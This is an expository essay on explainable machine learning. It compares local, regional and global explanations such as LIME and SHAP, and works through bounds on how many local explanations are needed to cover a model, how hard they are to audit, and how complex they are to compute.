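# Local and global explanations of machine-learning predictions, and the cost of covering every input with local ones

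## What local and global explanations are

A machine-learning model turns a set of input values, called features, into a prediction, such as the price of a house from its size and age, or a patient's risk of heart disease from blood pressure and cholesterol. Many accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. The field of explainable AI offers simpler accounts of what these models do. A local explanation is a simple account of a model's behaviour at one input and inputs like it. A global explanation is a single simple account meant to hold for all inputs. Local explanations are usually more accurate where they apply, but each applies to few inputs, so a person who wants to understand the whole model may need a great many of them.

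### A model that nobody can simply read

House prices make a convenient example because most people have some idea of what should raise or lower them. In *Incremental XAI*, a study of which explanations people remember and can use, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) started with records of 21,613 house sales in King County, which includes Seattle. They kept four of the 22 features: the number of bathrooms, the living area, the age of the house and a grade for construction quality, which runs from 6 (lowest) to 13 in their material. They then trained a random forest to predict the price.

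A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. One tree is a series of yes-or-no tests (is the living area under 2,500 square feet? is the grade above 8?) that ends in a price, and anybody can read it. With a thousand trees, the predicted price of a house is the average of a thousand prices, each reached through its own series of tests, so no single series explains the prediction. Raising the grade from 6 to 7 sends the house down a different branch in some trees but not in others.

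Neural networks are no easier to understand. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a person may have the code and the value of every coefficient and still be unable to tell how a prediction came about, because there are so many parameters, arranged in such a complicated way. Even much smaller models can be hard to grasp. Christoph Molnar writes in his textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* that a model with more than a handful of parameters probably does not fit into an average person's short-term memory, and that people cannot picture even a linear model with five features. The same limit applies to explanations, because they are also sets of numbers or rules that someone has to take in.

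### Global, local and regional

The input space is the set of all inputs the model could receive, here every combination of bathrooms, living area, grade and age. The data usually fill only part of it; few people build a five-bathroom house of 1,000 square feet, though the forest will put a price on one. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the predictions of a complex one, and the usual choice for prices is a weighted sum:

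estimate = w₀ + w₁ × bathrooms + w₂ × living area + w₃ × grade + w₄ × age

Each of w₁ to w₄ is a factor, a number that multiplies a feature's value. A factor of $17k for bathrooms means two bathrooms contribute $34k. The intercept, w₀, is a fixed amount that does not depend on any feature.

To get a global explanation, Bo and colleagues fitted these five numbers once, on the whole training set, choosing the values that minimized the squared errors. They measured the errors against the forest's predictions rather than the actual sale prices, because the surrogate is meant to describe the forest, including its mistakes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation's output matches the model's. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call it fidelity and distinguish it from accuracy, which compares a prediction with the truth. The forest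 missed the true price by $139k on average for houses held back from training, so a perfectly faithful explanation would have the same average error on those houses.

A local explanation can have the same form, but its five numbers come from a fit near one house and are meant to hold only there. Another house gets its own five. Molnar's chapter illustrates this with a flat of 100 square metres. Price may rise with size along a complicated curve over the whole market, but a straight line may fit well enough between 90 and 110 square metres. In the King County data, the global explanation differed from the forest's prediction by $68.4k on average, and the local ones differed by $32.4k.

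A regional explanation (some papers say "subglobal") falls between a local and a global one. It is a simple account that holds for one stated part of the input space. Bo and colleagues split the houses at 2,500 square feet of living area and fitted five numbers on each side, which brought the average error to $48.5k. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability*, from the course Interpretable Machine Learning, recommend regional explanations where local ones group well without much loss of detail. Finding good boundaries is a separate problem with its own methods.

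Calling an explanation "global" can overstate what it provides. In the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, global interpretability means that a person can follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. Five numbers that miss by $68k on average do not meet this definition, even though they apply to every input.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines local explanations more formally. A local explanation at an input x consists of a region R that contains x and a simple model g that should agree with the complex model inside R. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same idea, a transparent model with high fidelity on a suitable region of the input space. The local mass is the share of the data that falls inside R. If R contains only x, g can be perfectly faithful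 by repeating the prediction, which explains nothing. If R is the whole input space, g has to replace the complex model altogether. Useful explanations lie between these extremes, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg decline to name an ideal local mass.

### How LIME produces a local explanation

The best-known method for local explanations is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It needs no access to the model's internals, only the predictions the model returns for given inputs. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how the standard code handles tables of numbers. For a single house, it works as follows.

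1. Perturb the input. LIME invents a large number of artificial houses. It first divides each feature into bins, four by default, that hold equal shares of the training data. For every artificial house it picks a bin at random on each feature and draws a value inside that bin.
2. Query the model. LIME runs the forest on each artificial house and records the predicted price.
3. Weight the samples by closeness. An artificial house that shares all its bins with the real one gets weight 1. If it lies in a different bin on m features, its weight is exp(−m / 2ν²), where ν, the bandwidth, is a setting that controls how fast the weight falls off.
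4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME looks for the coefficients that minimise the sum of weight × (forest's price − surrogate's price)², plus a penalty for complexity. "Sparse" means that few coefficients differ from zero. Ribeiro and colleagues enforce this with a cap on the number of features, select that many with the Lasso (a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero) and then fit the survivors by ordinary least squares.

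The whole procedure is cheap. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a thousand-tree forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

How local the result is depends on step 3. With four features and four bins each, an artificial house falls in the same bins as the real one on all four features once in 256 draws, so about 20 of 5,000 samples are that close. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) accordingly describes the default sample as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, with weights meant to compensate. Their effect may be mild. At a bandwidth of 1.5, for instance, an artificial house that differs from the real one on every feature still counts 0.41 times as much as one that matches on all of them. A narrower bandwidth makes the fit more local, but the fit then relies on fewer samples.

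Garreau and von Luxburg also worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. When the model is linear, LIME meets two minimal requirements by returning coefficients proportional to the true ones and giving zero to features the model does not use. But some choices of bandwidth make a coefficient vanish, and for models that cut the input space into boxes, such as decision trees and the random forests that average them, LIME produces artefacts that can mislead.

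### How SHAP differs

SHAP, the other widely used method, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It answers a different question: how did the prediction for this house get from the average prediction to where it is? SHAP starts with the average over the data, when nothing about the house is known. It then fixes the features at the house's own values one at a time, averaging over those not yet fixed, and notes how far the expected price moves at each step. The order makes a difference. A good grade may add more to the price once the large living area is already in the sum. So SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders, of which four features have 24. The resulting SHAP values always add up exactly:

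prediction = average prediction + φ(bathrooms) + φ(living area) + φ(grade) + φ(age)

The idea comes from Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies all three of these conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, an absent feature contributes zero, and a feature's contribution never shrinks if the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect.

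One version of SHAP, Kernel SHAP, finds the values with a weighted linear regression, so it looks much like LIME, but the two set their weights differently. LIME gives a sample less weight the further it is from the house. Kernel SHAP ignores that distance and weights each combination by how many of the house's own values it keeps. With four features, a combination that keeps one value gets a weight of 1/4, one that keeps two gets 1/8, and one that keeps three gets 1/4. Bo and colleagues describe both LIME and SHAP as regressions on instances similar to the target, which fits LIME much better than SHAP.

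A SHAP value is also an amount, not a factor. For a linear model with independent features, it equals factor × (value − average value). Suppose each bathroom adds $17k to the predicted price and the average house has two. A house with three bathrooms gets a SHAP value of +$17k, a house with one gets −$17k, and a house with two gets zero, although the factor is $17k in all three cases. Someone who sees only the zero could easily conclude that bathrooms do not affect the prediction.

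SHAP values also come without any statement of where they hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had to leave SHAP out of their definition of a local explanation because it is unclear which region its values apply to or what simple model they represent. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) computed SHAP values for models that predict heart disease. In one plot, they compared a patient with the 50 most similar patients and found that the value for age was positive for some and negative for others, even among people of nearly the same age. A doctor who saw only the first patient's value could not tell that the sign varied among similar patients.

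Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical version of this complaint in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the candidate models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does, and they measure complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP values are informative about shallow decision trees but not about trees of unrestricted size. The 2026 paper's remedy is to publish the SHAP values with a box around the patient and, for each feature, a tolerance within which its SHAP value stays throughout the box. If the tolerances are tight enough, the explanation becomes informative. The model's output inside the box also differs from the patient's prediction by no more than the sum of the tolerances.

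### One house

Bo and colleagues show a local LIME explanation for a small, old house of the lowest grade. Their factors multiply the actual feature values, which amounts to using LIME without the bins. The last column below gives the factors of their regional explanation for all houses under 2,500 square feet.

| Feature | Value | Local factor | Local contribution | Regional factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
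| Bathrooms | 1.75 | −$2.2k | −$3.8k | +$16k |
| Living area (thousand sq ft) | 1.5 | −$18k | −$27k | +$63k |
| Grade | 6 | −$7.1k | −$43k | +$120k |
| Age (years) | 66 | +$0.19k | +$12k | about +$2.4k |
| Intercept | | +$396k | +$396k | −$697k |

Multiplying and adding the rounded local figures gives about $335k. The study's software, which calculates in full precision, gives $336k. The forest also predicts $336k, and the two results differ by 0.077%. The regional factors give $314k for the same house, so the local explanation is much more faithful to the forest at this one input.

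Yet its factors look absurd, because bathrooms, space and better construction all lower the price, and age raises it. A negative factor can be correct. Molnar's chapter describes a linear model that includes both the size of a home and its number of rooms, and rooms get a negative factor because, at a fixed size, more rooms means smaller ones. The amounts here are also small. One more grade takes $7.1k off a $336k house, about 2%, and most of the estimate comes from the intercept. Probably the forest's predictions are nearly flat around this house, which is at the cheap end of the market, and the fit has picked up a slight tilt. LIME's trouble with tree-based models may have contributed.

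The close match at $336k does not show that the factors are right. Infinitely many combinations of the five adjustable numbers would give the same total, including an intercept of $336k with every factor at zero. Running the forest on the same house at grade 7 would test the grade factor, because the local explanation implies that the price would fall by $7.1k and the regional one implies that it would rise by $120k.

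The local factors fail badly for houses unlike this one. Another example in the same study is a 16-year-old house with 2.5 bathrooms and 2,800 square feet, which the forest prices at $645k. The small house's factors price it at $301k if its grade is 6 and $251k if its grade is 13. Both estimates are less than half the forest's price, and the higher grade gives the lower estimate. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned from the start that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness everywhere, and that a feature that matters a great deal overall may hardly matter locally.

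### How much there is to learn

If one explanation cannot stand in for the others, a reader who wants to understand the whole model has to learn several. Bo and colleagues measure how much the reader has to learn by counting factors. A global explanation has n factors, k regional explanations have kn, and N local explanations have Nn. For the house prices, n is 5 (four factors plus the intercept), so the global explanation takes 5 numbers and the two regional ones take 10 in total. Separate local explanations for all 21,613 houses would take 108,065.

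That last figure is an upper limit for these houses, because neighbouring explanations may agree. With LIME's default bins, many of them must agree. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, given enough samples, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into. Four features with four bins each make 256 combinations, so there can be at most 256 different explanations, or 1,280 numbers, however many houses there are, though this limit does not apply to LIME without bins.

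Besides the factors, a reader needs to know which houses an explanation applies to. For the regional explanations, this takes only one more number, the boundary at 2,500 square feet. LIME with its default bins gives a range for each feature it lists, so a reader can check whether a new house falls into the same ranges as an old one. SHAP values and LIME explanations without bins, like the one for the small house above, have no such boundaries, so the reader has to guess which old explanation is near enough to apply to a new house.

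## How many local explanations full coverage requires

If each explanation applies to at most a share p of the data, N explanations apply to at most N × p of it, so covering all the data takes at least 1/p explanations. For example, if no local explanation of the house-price forest held for more than 1% of the houses, covering every house would take at least 100 explanations, or 500 numbers at five numbers each. Covering 90% of the houses would take at least 90 explanations.

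A set of explanations reaches this minimum only if every region is as large as the limit allows and no two overlap. Explanations made for randomly chosen houses overlap. Suppose every house has a 1% chance of falling inside the region of a randomly chosen explanation. The chance that N such explanations all miss it is 0.99 to the power N, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. Covering 95% of houses on average therefore takes 299 random explanations, compared with the counting bound of 95. Choosing the explanations carefully can close much of that gap.

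The minimum number of explanations also depends on the error tolerance. An explanation that may be off by $50k holds for more houses than one that may be off by only $5k, so a stricter tolerance lowers p and raises the minimum.

### Covering the data or the input space

Covering a dataset takes at most one local explanation per record, but covering the whole input space can take more because that space also includes combinations of features that no real house has.

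The two costs can be very different. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, give an example with two features and the model

f = x₁ − β × x₁ × x₂²

where β is a large positive number. In all the data, x₂ happens to be zero, so the model's output is simply x₁. One linear explanation with a factor of 1 covers every record perfectly. Away from the line x₂ = 0 the output bends sharply, and the larger β is, the more straight pieces it takes to follow it.

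This affects methods that generate artificial inputs around the one they explain. If the artificial inputs spread equally in both directions around the origin, with a variance of 1, the best linear fit gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 − β. When β = 10, that coefficient is −9, although the true coefficient for every real input is +1. LIME also fits its explanations to artificial inputs, so it risks a similar error.

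The coverage a person needs depends on their question. A reviewer who checks last year's loan decisions needs explanations that hold for those applicants. An applicant who asks what would happen if her income doubled and nothing else changed may be asking about an input unlike any in the data.

### A function cut into boxes

For the input space, a simple case allows an exact calculation. Take the sum of squared features,

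f = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²

with every feature between 0 and 1. Each explanation is a linear formula that must stay within 0.01 of f throughout its region, and the regions are equal boxes with sides of length h.

With one feature, the box is an interval. The straight line that joins the two ends of the curve x² lies above the curve, by h²/4 at the midpoint. Lowering the line by half that amount leaves an error of h²/8 at the middle and at both ends, and no other straight line does better. With d features the errors add up, because an input can sit at the end of all its intervals at once. The best achievable error on a box is therefore

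d × h² / 8

To keep this at or below 0.01, h must not exceed √(0.08/d). With one feature, h can be up to 0.28, so four intervals are enough. With four features, h can be at most 0.141, so each feature needs eight intervals and full coverage requires 8⁴ = 4,096 boxes.

| Features | Slices per feature | Boxes | Numbers in all the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 7 | 343 | 1,372 |
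| 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 20,480 |
| 10 | 12 | about 62 billion | about 681 billion |

The number of slices per feature increases slowly, but the number of boxes grows quickly because each added feature multiplies it. Loosening the tolerance to an error of 0.04 cuts the 4,096 boxes to 256, but the number still multiplies with each added feature.

The grid is not the main reason so many regions are needed. Along any straight line through the cube, f has the same curvature as x², so two points in a convex region (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points) can be at most 0.28 apart. Of all shapes that meet this limit, a ball 0.28 across has the largest volume, and in four dimensions it fills about 0.2% of the cube. Covering the cube with convex regions of any shape therefore takes at least 507 of them. With ten features, the minimum exceeds 120 million.

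Four curves, one per feature, explain the four-feature function exactly. A reader looks up x₁² on the first plot, x₂² on the second and so on, and adds the results. If each explanation can give only a constant output for its box, many more are needed. The function is steepest near the corner where all features equal 1, and staying within 0.01 of it there takes 400 slices per feature, or 25.6 billion boxes. The same function therefore needs 25.6 billion constants, 4,096 linear formulas or four curves, depending on which simple forms the explainer may use.

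The curves work because each feature contributes separately. If the effect of living area on price depends on the grade, separate curves for area and grade won't show this, and the reader needs a surface that covers both features together.

### Three spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that covering only real data, rather than the whole input space as the boxes do, is not guaranteed to take fewer local explanations. They consider models that sort inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, so the simple model g in their definition of a local explanation is a simple classifier. The local loss is the share of the data inside the region R on which g and the complex model disagree.

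To judge a whole set of explanations, they fix a threshold for the local loss and measure the share of inputs whose loss is at or above it. They prefer this to an average, which could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

Their example places the data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third on each. The middle sphere has radius 1. The outer sphere's radius is larger by 1/(3,584 × d²), which is about three millionths in ten dimensions, and the inner sphere's radius is even closer to 1. The model assigns −1 to the middle sphere and +1 to the other two. An explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, which splits the ball with a flat boundary.

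At any point on the outer sphere, every such explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3 to the power 1 − d. The proof assumes at least five dimensions. A flat boundary can separate two neighbouring spheres only over a patch so small that both are nearly flat. Over a larger patch, the spheres curve away from the boundary and most pairs of neighbouring points fall on the same side of it, so it misclassifies one point in each of those pairs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that a flat boundary has an error of at least 1/3 on large matching patches of two neighbouring spheres, and that such patches contain at least half the data in any large ball. The loss over the whole ball is therefore at least 1/6.

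A minimum number of explanations follows from the counting bound. The outer sphere holds a third of the data. If each explanation made at one of its points has a local loss below 1/6, each covers at most 3 to the power 1 − d, so covering the outer sphere takes at least

(1/3) ÷ 3^(1−d) = 3^(d−2)

explanations. That is 27 in five dimensions, 6,561 in ten and about 387 million in twenty.

This case is artificial, with gaps chosen so that flat boundaries would fail, and the model can be described very briefly using the input's distance from the origin. It returns −1 if that distance is close to 1, and +1 otherwise. As with the four curves, one rule replaces thousands of local explanations once the explainer can use the right quantity. With a real model, the explainer has to find that quantity first, which may be the hard part.

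Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect practical methods to produce such tiny regions for images, though they argue this without measuring it. Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps over the pixels of one picture, and a linear classifier built from such a map would hardly work on a different picture. The two authors are more hopeful about Anchors, a method that returns a box of inputs in which the prediction hardly ever changes. On tables with few features, Anchors searches for boxes that contain as much of the data as possible.

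### Why small regions are hard to check

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use the word "locality" for the smallest local mass at any input. The number of explanations needed for coverage can be far smaller than 1/locality. If one explanation holds for 99.9% of the data and another for the remaining 0.1%, the locality is 0.001, but two explanations cover everything. The counting bound depends on the largest local mass. The smallest only limits how many regions can fit without overlapping, in this case to at most 1,000.

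Locality largely determines how much data an outsider needs to check the explanations. For example, a company that screens job applications with a model may have an interest in making its decisions look fair. A group of applicants could check the explanations by pooling the ones they received, along with the decisions. In the paper's setting, such an auditor gets a random sample of inputs, each with the model's output and a local explanation, including the explanation's region. The auditor cannot choose inputs, run the model again or look inside it, and has to estimate what share of all explanations have a local loss above the threshold.

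To test one explanation, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. If the region holds a share λ of the data, on average one in every 1/λ applicants falls inside it. At the limit in the ten-dimensional spheres example, that is one applicant in 19,683.

Pooling weak evidence from many regions might seem a way around this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that it does not help in the worst case. For any auditor and almost any data distribution, there are a model and a set of explanations with locality λ for which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than roughly

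c / (ε × λ^(1 − c′ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two error margins the auditor accepts, one on the threshold and one on the estimated share. Both c and c′ are fixed constants. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so the requirement grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

About that much data is also enough for a method that divides the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half on the inputs in the other. With a threshold γ, a margin ε₁ on the threshold and a margin ε₂ on the share, the method needs on the order of 1/ε₂² + 1/(λ × γ² × ε₁²) inputs, apart from logarithmic factors. Checking therefore takes fewer inputs when the regions are large. Explanations that pass may still mislead in some other way, since the test only establishes that they match the model.

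The result depends heavily on the auditor's restricted access. An auditor who can run the model on inputs they choose can fill a region with test cases instead of waiting for applicants who fall in it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see giving auditors more access to the model as the only workable option in high dimensions.

### How much neighbourhoods overlap

The counting bound ignores overlap between regions. Li and colleagues measure it with a quantity they call the disjointedness factor. Each of m data points has a neighbourhood, described by a probability density pᵢ that is high near the point and low far away. The factor is

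ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) × Σ pᵢ(x)² ) dx

where the sum runs over the m points and the integral over the input space. If all the neighbourhoods are identical, ρ equals 1. If no two of them overlap, ρ equals √m, or 100 for a sample of 10,000.

The values in between have a simple meaning in the special case where every neighbourhood spreads evenly over the same share q of the data and every input lies in the same number of neighbourhoods. Then ρ = 1/√q, so ρ² = 1/q, which is the counting bound again. If each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data, ρ is 10 and ρ² is 100. Li and colleagues accordingly describe ρ as a bound on the effective number of pieces. It can stay small even when every point has its own explanation, if neighbouring regions share most of their inputs.

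They introduced the factor ρ to answer a different question, namely whether a model that is easy to explain locally also predicts well on new data. Their bound on a model's test error includes its training error, the mismatch between the model and its local explanations, and ρ multiplied by the complexity of a single explanation. That complexity typically shrinks like 1/√m as the sample size m grows. If the neighbourhoods are disjoint, ρ grows like √m, which cancels this decrease and makes the bound useless.

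Wider neighbourhoods overlap more, which lowers ρ, but each linear formula then has to fit more of the model, which raises the mismatch. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by training neural networks on several tabular datasets from the public UCI archive and varying the neighbourhood width. With very narrow neighbourhoods, ρ grew quickly, and with very wide ones, the explanations approached a single global linear model. At some widths in between, ρ grew only about as fast as m to the power 0.2 without the mismatch becoming too large. At that rate, a hundred times more data multiplies ρ by about 2.5, compared with 10 for disjoint neighbourhoods.

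These were tables with fairly few features. Li and colleagues note that the usual neighbourhoods for images hardly overlap, so ρ stays close to its maximum.

The experiments also suggest that explanations shouldn't be as local as possible. Some methods fit their local explanations to real data points rather than artificial ones. A very narrow neighbourhood contains few real points, so an explanation can match the model's predictions at those points but not at new ones nearby. As Li and colleagues widened the neighbourhoods, the mismatch only grew on the data used for fitting, but on held-out data it fell over some range of widths before rising. Slightly larger regions can therefore reduce the number of explanations needed and make each one more reliable.

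### Counting the linear pieces of a neural network

A neural network built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, can be described by a set of local explanations. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise ("off"). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a single linear formula. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) derives the formula for each pattern of on and off units, and shows that the network is equivalent to a finite set of linear models, each valid in its own convex region. These models match the network exactly in their regions, whereas LIME's only approximate the model they explain.

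N units have 2^N possible on-off patterns, so there can be at most 2^N regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) showed that depth lets the number of regions grow exponentially. A layer can fold its input, sending several separate parts of the input space to the same output. Any boundary the next layer creates then appears in each of those parts, as a cut through folded paper appears in many places when someone unfolds the sheet.

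For a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L, each at least n₀, they proved that some choice of weights produces at least

⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Take two inputs and three layers of 32 units. Each of the first two layers contributes a factor of 16² = 256, and the last contributes 1 + 32 + 496 = 529. The product is 34,668,544. The same 96 units in a single layer could produce at most 4,657.

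Networks trained in practice fall far short of this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count began close to the number of units, dipped early in training, then recovered and stayed in the same range through 20 passes over the data. A line through the input space of a 96-unit network would cross roughly 96 regions.

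In a companion paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they trained a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, the same size as in the calculation above. It started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. They then made it memorize random points with random labels, a task that should favor having many regions, but the number changed only by a small factor. Montúfar and colleagues proved that a network of this size can have about 7,500 times as many regions as this one started with.

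Hanin and Rolnick explain that a unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves. Its weighted sum must cross the switching point many times, which requires either very steep slopes or carefully coordinated weights. Random starting weights rarely provide this, and ordinary training seems to have trouble learning it. They illustrate this with a known network that computes a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth using only 3n + 4 units, so 34 units give 1,024 teeth. Adding modest random noise to its weights destroys most of the pattern. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that small enough changes to the weights preserve all the regions, so such networks are possible, but the probability of finding one may be tiny.

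The typical number of regions can still be large, even though it is far below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick estimate it as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by the factorial of the number of inputs. For 96 units and the four house features, that is 96⁴/24, or about 3.5 million. Their theorem gives no improvement on 2^N when there are more inputs than units, as in a small network that takes 784 pixels as input. In their experiments, they counted regions only along lines and across planes, because counting becomes too slow in higher dimensions.

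An exact explanation also holds only very close to its input. For points sampled to resemble the MNIST data, Hanin and Rolnick found that the nearest boundary was on average between 0.4/n and 1.5/n away, where n is the number of units. In a network of 100 units, that is a distance of 0.004 to 0.015.

The number of regions is still a poor estimate of how many explanations a person needs, because it counts the formulas required for exact agreement, and most people would accept an approximation that uses fewer. Neighbouring regions may have nearly identical formulas, so a reader who accepts a small error can use one formula for many of them. For example, if a network copied the curve x² almost perfectly with 100 short pieces, four straight lines could still describe it to within about 0.01.

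The number of local explanations required is itself hard to determine. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region that can give different counts. Counting is #P-hard under all six, which makes it at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. With two or more hidden layers, even approximating the number of regions is NP-hard under most of the definitions, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist.

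### When a few explanations are enough

Smooth models need fewer local explanations, because a linear formula stays accurate further from its starting point. In the four-feature example, halving the function's curvature reduces the 4,096 boxes to 625, and halving it again leaves 256. Günther and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every data point must already be simple. Their proven results include one about gradient explanations, which report the model's slope at one input. Such an explanation is not informative in their sense if the model is known only to have a slope everywhere, because the model could turn sharply right next to the input. The explanation becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature have known, sufficiently low limits.

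Shallow decision trees need few local explanations for a similar reason. A tree with at most three yes-or-no questions on the way to any prediction has at most eight endpoints. Each endpoint gives one prediction for one box of inputs, so eight constant explanations cover the entire input space. Developers can also train models to be easier to explain. Li and colleagues trained some of their networks with a penalty for poor local fit, and the mismatch with the local explanations fell on every dataset.

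The number of boxes needed often depends more on how many features affect the prediction than on how many are in the table. If only two of ten features enter the sum of squares, the other eight need no slicing, and full coverage takes 25 boxes instead of 62 billion. The reduction is smaller when different features matter in different parts of the input space, because a feature can be left out only where it doesn't affect the prediction.

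Dependencies between features can have much the same effect. High-dimensional data often lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than there are features, as in Li and colleagues' two-feature example, where all the data sat on a line and one formula covered them. The number of explanations needed then depends on the dimension and shape of the surface. A gently bending curve through a ten-dimensional space, for example, has to be divided only along its length. The three spheres are also surfaces, but they have only one dimension fewer than the space around them, so covering them still takes exponentially many explanations.

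Explanations that cover only such a surface may also fail to show which features the model uses. Li and colleagues extend their example with a third feature, x₃, that always equals x₁ in the data and that the model ignores. The formulas x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ then fit every record equally well. But raising x₁ alone by one unit raises the prediction by one, whereas −x₁ + 2x₃ implies that it falls by one.

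## Whether global explanations are harder to compute than local ones

Some kinds of explanation are easier to compute for a whole model than for a single prediction.

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or the cube. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. No program solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time unless P = NP, which would mean that a computer can also find those solutions in polynomial time.

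### Sufficient reasons

The results below concern explanations that name features without giving factors. A sufficient reason is a set of features that, when fixed, determines the model's prediction whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a loan model has three yes-or-no features: a high income, a guarantor and a clean credit record. It approves applicants who have a clean record and at least one of the other two. For an applicant who has all three, a high income and a clean record are together a sufficient reason for approval, because the model approves anyone who has both, with or without a guarantor. A guarantor and a clean record are also a sufficient reason. A clean record alone is not, because the model rejects applicants who have neither of the other two.

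Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define this formally. Let (x_S; z_rest) be an input that takes the features in the set S from x and all others from z. Then S is a local sufficient reason for x if

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every z

and a global sufficient reason if the equation holds for every x and every z. In the loan example, only the full set of three features passes the global test, because each feature decides the outcome for somebody. Income does so for applicants with a clean record and no guarantor.

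The probabilistic versions allow exceptions. S is a local δ-sufficient reason for x if

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random input. The global version averages this probability over all inputs x and requires the average to reach δ. That average can hide weak spots. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, fixing income and record gives an average of 87.5%, but for applicants with a clean record and a low income the figure is only 50%.

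### Which task is harder depends on the model

Bassan and colleagues (2024) compared the local and global versions of five questions for three types of model, all with yes-or-no features and two possible outputs. Each cell gives the local difficulty first and the global one second.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial / polynomial | polynomial / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
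| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete / polynomial | polynomial / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
| How often does fixing this set preserve the prediction? | polynomial / polynomial | #P-complete / #P-complete | #P-complete / #P-complete |
| Is this feature redundant (in no minimal sufficient reason)? | coNP-complete / polynomial | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
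| Is this feature necessary (in every sufficient reason)? | polynomial / polynomial | polynomial / polynomial | polynomial / coNP-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes for an NP-complete problem, or no for a coNP-complete one. Neither kind can be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP. Researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete and Π₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still. The global task is harder than the local one in three of the 15 cells, easier in four, and in the same complexity class in the other eight.

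Linear models are easy to explain locally because each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to the score. A program can rank the features and keep the largest contributions until the rest cannot change the decision. A global explanation has to consider every possible input, for example to determine whether a feature can ever change the decision. Suppose a model approves anyone who scores at least 14, and its features are worth 4, 7, 9 and 1 points. The one-point feature matters only if some of the others add up to exactly 13, and 4 + 9 does. With a threshold of 15, the feature would never matter, because no combination of the others adds up to 14. Checking whether some of the numbers in a set add up to an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is hard when there are many numbers, and Bassan and colleagues derive their result from it.

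They read it as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability. This conclusion depends on defining a model as interpretable if a program can compute its explanations efficiently. Anyone with the four weights and the threshold already has a complete global description of the model, but it is hard to find out which weights never make a difference.

For decision trees, the global task is easier because there is exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. This follows from a proof by Bassan and colleagues that the features shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form one. A program finds the minimal set by starting with all features and trying to drop each feature once, in any order. To test a set, it compares the tree's endpoints in pairs and checks whether inputs with the same values for those features can still reach different outputs.

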